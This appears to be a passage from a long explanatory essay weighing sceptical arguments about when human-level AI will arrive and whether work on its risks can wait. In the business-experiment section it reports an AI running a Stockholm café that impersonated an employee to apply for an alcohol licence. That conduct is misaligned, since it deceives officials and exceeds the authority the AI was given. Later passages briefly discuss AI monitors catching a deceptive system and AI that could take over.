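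Tadepalli also doubts that AI is already giving its makers a decisive advantage in research. Google DeepMind seemed to have fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-2026, but its public models nearly caught up within months. If better internal models were the main source of progress, a company with weaker ones should have fallen further behind. DeepMind may have had stronger internal models than outsiders thought, which would weaken this evidence.

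### Learning from the physical world

LeCun argues that language models are learning from the wrong material. He compares a large model with a four-year-old child. The model is trained on nearly all the text on the internet, about 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of roughly three bytes each, or about 10^14 bytes. A person reading eight hours a day would need half a million years to read it all. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second, so the child has also taken in about 10^14 bytes through its eyes.

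LeCun concludes that human-level AI will have to learn mainly from video and other sensory data. He wants models that plan by predicting what will happen next in a simplified description of a scene, instead of predicting every pixel. In November 2025 he announced a company to build them. The forum post *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* argues that, despite years of research, AI can't yet learn from video in anything like the way it learns from text, and that more data and computing power won't solve the problem.

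Counting bytes exaggerates the importance of sight, because one second of vision is usually almost the same as the next. Children born blind receive almost none of this visual data and still learn to reason, although they learn about objects by touch. Language models have learned far more about the physical world from text than LeCun expected in 2022. His argument is most persuasive about robots and vision, where AI still does worst.

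It also gives little indication of when human-level AI might arrive. LeCun thinks the industry is taking the wrong approach, and he has raised money to develop a different one. If his models work, human-level AI could arrive within the five to ten years he estimates.

### Four unknowns

Wiblin thinks fully automated AI research could be possible in 2028, and evidence from the first half of 2026 brought his dates forward by about a year. But he also thinks getting there could easily take until the mid-2030s, for four reasons.

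**Nobody knows which skills automated research needs.** Writing code is only part of the job, and it takes up less of researchers' time as AI does more of it. AI might have to match the insights of the most brilliant researchers, or, as Wiblin allows, many fast, mediocre AI researchers might be enough.

**Current models may lack something crucial.** Wiblin suggests this could be the ability to learn from few examples, to cope with very unfamiliar situations, or to have original insights. In the episode, recorded on 3 July 2026, he said that AI had not yet produced the renaissance in mathematics he once expected. AI's best mathematical result at the time was a disproof of a conjecture about distances between points. Two Millennium Prize Problems were solved within the next five months. That weakens the case that models lack original insight, at least in mathematics, but it doesn't show that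 they can learn from few examples or cope with very unfamiliar situations.

A recent example gives reason for caution about such lists. In the autumn of 2025, many people in the industry thought that AI agents would stay unreliable until models could keep learning on the job or had some other major new design. Agents became useful that winter without either. As far as Wiblin can tell, more data, computing power and practice had made each step reliable enough for agents to complete long tasks.

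**Skill at checkable tasks may not spread to messy ones.** Outsiders don't know how much training on automatically scored tasks, such as programming, helps with anything else. Wiblin's evidence includes two real businesses that Andon Labs, an AI testing company, has put AIs in charge of. The AI running a café in Stockholm hired two baristas and dealt with Swedish officials. It also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them and impersonated an employee to apply for an alcohol licence. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The balance of a shop in San Francisco fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent.

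Many cafés run by people fail too, and earlier AI models couldn't have opened one. Wiblin describes the trend in messy work as a move from "catastrophic failure to mere failure". He thinks nobody can yet tell whether the gap between messy and clean tasks is growing or shrinking.

**Computing power may hold research back.** If progress is limited by the computing power available for experiments, replacing all of Anthropic's researchers with AI might only double its pace. Progress might instead speed up ten or 20 times. Even a doubling would matter, but it would not produce superintelligence within months.

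These unknowns make the timing uncertain more than they suggest a long wait, because each could turn out either way. Wiblin agrees with Paul Christiano, who wrote in March 2026 that forecasts of one to four years were consistent with existing trends.

### Which forecast is the cautious one?

The philosopher Stefan Schubert argues that doubting that human-level AI is near is no longer the cautious position. It seemed cautious for years because it didn't rely on speculation. Someone who is cautious about evidence distrusts long chains of reasoning and prefers clear trends. In 2020 the best-known forecast compared computers with estimates of the brain's computing power and gave a median date of about 2052, but the comparison was doubtful, and other reasonable assumptions moved the date by decades. METR's time horizons require fewer assumptions because they measure what AI can do, and revenue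 figures require even fewer. People who use AI every day are paying for it, and Schubert doesn't think it is cautious to assume that they are all wrong about its value.

He concludes that anyone who expects a very long wait must explain why these trends will slow sharply. But he accepts that new technical obstacles or political decisions could cause a long wait.

Yarrow Bouchard, a sceptic who replied in the comments, objected that a product can be useful without being a step towards AGI. Many industries have grown fast for a few years without taking over the world economy. Bouchard thinks we can't infer anything about the future from a trend unless we know what causes it and whether the cause will last.

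The revenue figures support part of this objection. Wiblin calculates that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its early 2026 rate, it would equal the whole world's output in early 2028, so growth had to slow. At that rate, annualised revenue would have passed $200 billion by September, but it rose from $47 billion in May to only about $65 billion. Even the slower rate would multiply revenue by about 2.6 in a year.

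Bouchard's demand for causes also applies to both sides. In March 2025, Todd named four causes of AI progress: larger training runs, reinforcement learning, more time for models to think when answering, and better software for running them as agents. He predicted that all four would keep working until 2028, and so far they have. A sceptic who expects a slowdown should likewise say which of them will stop working, and when. Shortages of data and computing power, which worry the AI100 panel, are plausible reasons for a slowdown.

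Schubert's argument is weakest on expert opinion, which a cautious person would normally respect. He cites a survey in which economists expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, even if AI outperformed top people at research and coding by 2030. He gives their forecast little weight because he thinks they hadn't considered such a scenario properly. He may be right, but he is relying on his judgement of their reasoning rather than on a clear trend.

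His argument defeats the idea that long timelines are the safe default, but it doesn't establish a particular date. AI's revenue and time horizons are better evidence about the next few years than about when AI will gain the last and hardest abilities.

### Speed and scale

Williams says the best sceptical arguments dispute the speed and scale of AI's advance, not its direction. The arguments about adoption, experiments and slow data fit that description, because none of them gives a reason to think AI will stop overtaking people at one task after another.

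If a missing ability, such as learning from few examples or understanding the physical world, turned out to be extremely hard to build, AI could remain uneven for decades and never meet Bostrom's definition. LeCun and Wiblin take these gaps seriously but don't expect that outcome.

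## If superhuman AI were decades away, could its risks be left for later?

Some sceptics who expect a long wait conclude that nobody needs to work on the risks of superhuman AI yet. The best-known version comes from Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who had built AI systems at Google before becoming chief scientist of Baidu, the Chinese search company. In a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said people might settle Mars in a few hundred years and suffer terribly from crowding and pollution, but nobody could usefully work on that today. An evil AI, he said, might be hundreds or thousands of years off, "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that".

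Ng thought human-level AI would need very different algorithms from those of 2015. Translation programs had been trained on nearly all the text that exists in both English and Chinese, yet they translated far worse than people who had read a tiny fraction of it. He repeated the Mars comparison in March 2016, as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*. He worried more about jobs, and a year later he told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that hype about evil AI was helping to "whitewash" their loss.

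Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, made a similar case in 2016. That year he also served on the AI100 panel that found no imminent threat. In Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, he said the dangers were "decades away if not centuries away". He agreed that AI could doom humanity over a thousand years, but didn't want that discussion to distract people from jobs and weapons.

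Their argument has three premises:

1. Superhuman AI is at least several decades away.
2. Work done now would do little to make it safer.
3. Attention paid to it now comes at the expense of harms that AI is already causing.

It also needs an assumption that neither of them stated, which is that people will see superhuman AI coming early enough to prepare.

### How long would preparation take?

Etzioni supported his view with a survey of fellows of the main American association for AI. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 of the 193 fellows he contacted answered. None expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% thought it would never arrive.

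Etzioni described 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in MIT Technology Review. They asked whether we should also ignore climate change because its worst effects are more than 25 years away. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, so giving that answer didn't imply a lack of concern.

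Russell answered Ng in October 2019, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He argued that the right time to start work on a danger depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the danger arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start. If superhuman AI is 40 years away and preparation takes 15, people can wait 25 years, but if preparation takes 40, they have to start now.

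This reply doesn't depend on expecting AI soon. Russell wrote elsewhere that there were "probably decades in which to plan". The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) is by two people who expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did. They wanted research to begin anyway, because they thought making such AI safe would take several decades of research and international coordination.

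Russell also thought the Mars comparison was wrong, because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies are spending heavily to build more capable AI. He suggested comparing AI development to a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

Kevin Kelly also used an asteroid analogy, but his asteroid was one that might hit the Earth some day, while Russell's is already on its way. Russell's analogy answers the claim that a distant danger can wait, but not Ng's claim that early work is useless. Engineers understand how asteroids move, and NASA has already changed the orbit of a small one by crashing a spacecraft into it, but in 2015 nobody could run a similar test on anything resembling superhuman AI.

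### A median date is not a safe date

The Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from the expert panel in spring 2026. The median answers imply an overall chance of AGI of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. An expected date of 2050 therefore doesn't mean there are 24 years to spare. The table shows what these chances mean if preparation takes 13 years.

| Work starts | Work finishes | Chance that AGI comes first |
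|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2039 | 20% |
| 2037 | 2050 | 40% |
| 2052 | 2065 | 60% |

Even an immediate start leaves a one-in-five chance of being too late, and a delay of 11 years doubles it.

These figures are approximate, because they combine medians and depend on when most panellists would agree that AGI exists. The panel's AGI is also a lower bar than superhuman AI, which could arrive later. But few people would stay in a house with a 2% chance of collapsing by 2039, and the figures would have to be many times too high for the risk to be small enough to ignore.

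### Would there be enough warning?

A more careful sceptic could propose waiting for signs that human-level AI is getting close. In 2020 Etzioni suggested some, which he called "canaries", including fully self-driving cars and AI doctors. If they appear 20 years before human-level AI, nobody has to predict when it will arrive.

Such signals are hard to rely on because AI's abilities are uneven. In 2025, AI reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad while self-driving taxis still worked only in some cities, so someone judging AI's progress by self-driving cars would have missed much of it.

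Forecasts can also change faster than people can prepare. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, notes that the average expected wait for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about five over a five-year period. Someone who planned at the start of that period to begin work 20 years before AGI would have expected to start in 30 years. Five years later, they would have been 15 years late.

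Dafoe and Russell give an older example. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. It still took nine years to build a reactor and twelve to build a bomb, so the world had some warning. But few people understood what it meant, and most of the later work was secret.

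Ord's median date for AI that could take over the world is 2038, with an 80% range from three to 100 years away. He thinks the uncertainty is unlikely to be resolved until the events are very close. He compares a government that picks whichever plausible date suits it to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as normal.

### When waiting makes sense

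Ord has also given the best argument for putting some of the work off. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord 2014) examines how the value of an hour's work depends on when someone does it. His main reason for delay is what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. Early researchers may work on the wrong problem, or on one that better tools will later make easy. At the time, human-level AI seemed to be 25 to 35 years off, and Ord thought it quite plausible that research on specific dangers was worth less than a tenth as much then as it would be later.

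He thought other kinds of work were worth more if they came early:

- **Changing direction.** A movement that is heading the wrong way loses less if it turns round sooner.
- **Building skills and influence.** People who acquire them early have longer to use them.
- **Growth.** An hour spent recruiting people could produce a hundred hours of work later.
- **Work that must happen in order.** Builders can't start on the tenth floor of a skyscraper before they have finished the ninth.

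Ord was least sure about the last of these, because examples from business suggest that a head start of a couple of years is often enough.

It can make sense to delay research but start training researchers now. Suppose a year of research has a 10% chance of being relevant when the danger arrives if it is done today, and an 80% chance if it is done in two decades. The research should wait, but someone who spends this year training two people, each of whom does a year of research in two decades, can expect 1.6 relevant years of work, 16 times as much as from doing the research now.

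Ord later added a point from Owen Cotton-Barratt, a colleague at Oxford, that favours doing some specific research straight away. If AI comes early, few people will have worked on its safety, so each extra year of work will matter more. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned this into a model. It compares work that would help if AI came within 20 years with work that would help if it came in the 50 years after that. He assumed that each doubling of the total work adds equally to the chance of success, so when the total is ten times as large, an extra year adds only a tenth as much. The value of work on the early case, relative to work on the later one, is the product of three ratios:

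- how likely the early case is compared with the later one
- how well aimed today's work on the early case is, compared with today's work on the later one
- how much work the later case will receive in total, compared with the early one

Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues to estimate three factors for comparing the value of work on the case where AI comes soon with work on the case where it comes later. The median estimate for the first factor, the likelihood of AI coming soon relative to later, was 0.22, which means they thought it four or five times as likely to come later. The medians for the other two were 1.5 and 10. Multiplying the three gives 3.3, so by this calculation work on the early case was still worth about three times as much.

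The result is sensitive to both the estimates and the choice of model. Estimates of the last ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30, and using 1.4 lowers the product to 0.46, which favours the later case. A second model, in which work done now attracts more work in future, also favours the later case. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models and that neither kind of work was vastly better than the other.

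### Did early safety work help?

Sceptics can reply that early safety research was often as badly aimed as Ng would have expected. Much of the theory before 2015 was about idealised agents whose goals somebody would write down. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and developers of language models train a model on examples and then try to find out what it has learned, rather than writing down its goals. Early theorists also didn't expect models to reason step by step in readable English. In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord treats this as an unexpected advantage for safety.

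*Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir by a professor who has argued about AI risk for 12 years, describes how researchers moved from fundamental questions to "pragmatic" work on existing systems. That work grew rapidly from 2020, once large language models made the problems obvious and the solutions commercially valuable. This fits Ng's view that people would know what to do once the systems existed.

But some early work proved useful. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2016) reports that a panel of AI researchers who met in 2008 and 2009 disagreed about superintelligence but saw a need to study how to specify what an AI should do, make it robust and control its behaviour. All three are central topics in safety research today.

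The clearest technical success is training on human feedback. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip without having to define one. They repeatedly asked people which of two short clips looked more like a backflip. Five years later OpenAI used the method to train language models to follow instructions, and people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times its size that wasn't.

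In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, a 2023 discussion, Ng called the move to instruction-following models "real progress" and said they were much less toxic. He opposed a pause in AI development but thought that "doubling down on AI safety" would be constructive, so by then he evidently knew of productive work to do.

Christiano's team tested their idea on real but very weak systems. That may be why it transferred so well, though one success can't prove it. It's also unclear whether the technique made the world safer overall, since it turned language models into products that millions of people wanted, which helped start a commercial race. *What just happened?*, a critical look back at the field, argues that alignment research (research on getting AI to do what people intend), judged on its record, is no longer "robustly good for the world" under any widely shared definition.

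Building a field seems to have been worthwhile, as Ord predicted. In his 2026 essay he recalls that when he met Allan Dafoe ten years earlier, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance". Hundreds of people now work on it, and many governments want their advice. Nobody can say how much safer they have made AI, but governments could not have trained them all in a few months.

Safety research is probably better aimed now than in 2014. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed safety researchers, many of whom expected the first human-level AI to be a larger language model with some additions. If so, researchers can already experiment on its predecessors. But if Yann LeCun is right that the industry has taken the wrong approach, some of today's research is as badly aimed as the early theory was.

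### Competition with present harms

The claim that talk of superhuman AI distracts people from present harms became much more common after ChatGPT came out. In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* shared this worry about stories of superintelligence, though they also considered such stories important.

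Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated various risks.

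The items about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but didn't consistently make them worry less about present harms. In the second experiment, these readers rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The third and largest experiment found no such drop. Every group in it thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

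This is good evidence that the public can worry about more than one kind of risk at once. It is much weaker evidence about Ng's and Etzioni's complaint, which was partly about how experts and governments use their time. Participants in the experiments didn't have to divide a budget, but a parliament has a limited number of days for debate, and a researcher who studies superintelligence has less time to study unemployment.

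Some measures address both present harms and the risks of superhuman AI. In the same 2016 interview in which he called fears of a takeover overblown, Etzioni proposed "AI guardians", AI systems that would monitor other AI systems. His example was a loan program that might discriminate by race without using race as a variable, because postcodes can reveal it. Such a monitor could also help to catch a more capable system deceiving its owners, although a very capable system would be harder to catch. Training on human feedback, which came from research into how to give AI the right goals, reduced toxic speech.

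Some measures help with only the nearer harms of AI or only the risks of superhuman AI. Retraining lorry drivers addresses job losses, for example, while a theory of how a superhuman AI might reason could help keep it under control. Such measures compete for money, and how to divide it depends on how likely and how bad each harm is. If superhuman AI is decades away, that is a reason to give its risks a smaller share, but not to give them nothing.

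### Short waits and long ones

If superhuman AI arrives within a few years, as the AI Futures Project expects, the first premise of the timeline objection is false. Ord's advice also changes, because recruits and new institutions may not be ready in time and research on existing models becomes more urgent. In Cotton-Barratt's first model, anyone who thinks AI is as likely to come within 20 years as in the following 50 would replace his 0.22 with 1, which makes work on the early case worth 15 times as much as work on the later one.

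The objection has also become weaker for people who expect a longer wait. Ord cites Helen Toner's observation that, before ChatGPT, "short" timelines meant 10 to 20 years, and people who held them thought it was time to start preparing. Many people whose timelines are considered long today expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years. Anyone reusing Ng's 2015 argument would have to be confident that superhuman AI is a century or more away.

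People who expect superhuman AI to be decades away still have good reason to choose different work from those who expect it soon. Ord advises them to rely less on the details of today's models, companies and governments, and to take on projects that need many years. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that takes five years to have any effect keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He thinks people who work on AI risk have neglected such projects. He also warns that if they keep predicting early dates that pass without incident, the public may stop listening.

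Doubters also have reason to be careful about laws. A badly aimed law constrains a whole industry and can be hard to repeal, whereas a badly aimed research project only wastes some money. Gizmodo reports that LeCun has compared regulating AI now to regulating jet airlines before anyone had invented them. The history of aviation doesn't fully support him. The United States began licensing pilots and inspecting aircraft in 1926, about 25 years before the first jet airliner carried passengers. Those rules didn't cover jet engines, but when jets arrived, the country already had inspectors and people who knew how to investigate a crash.
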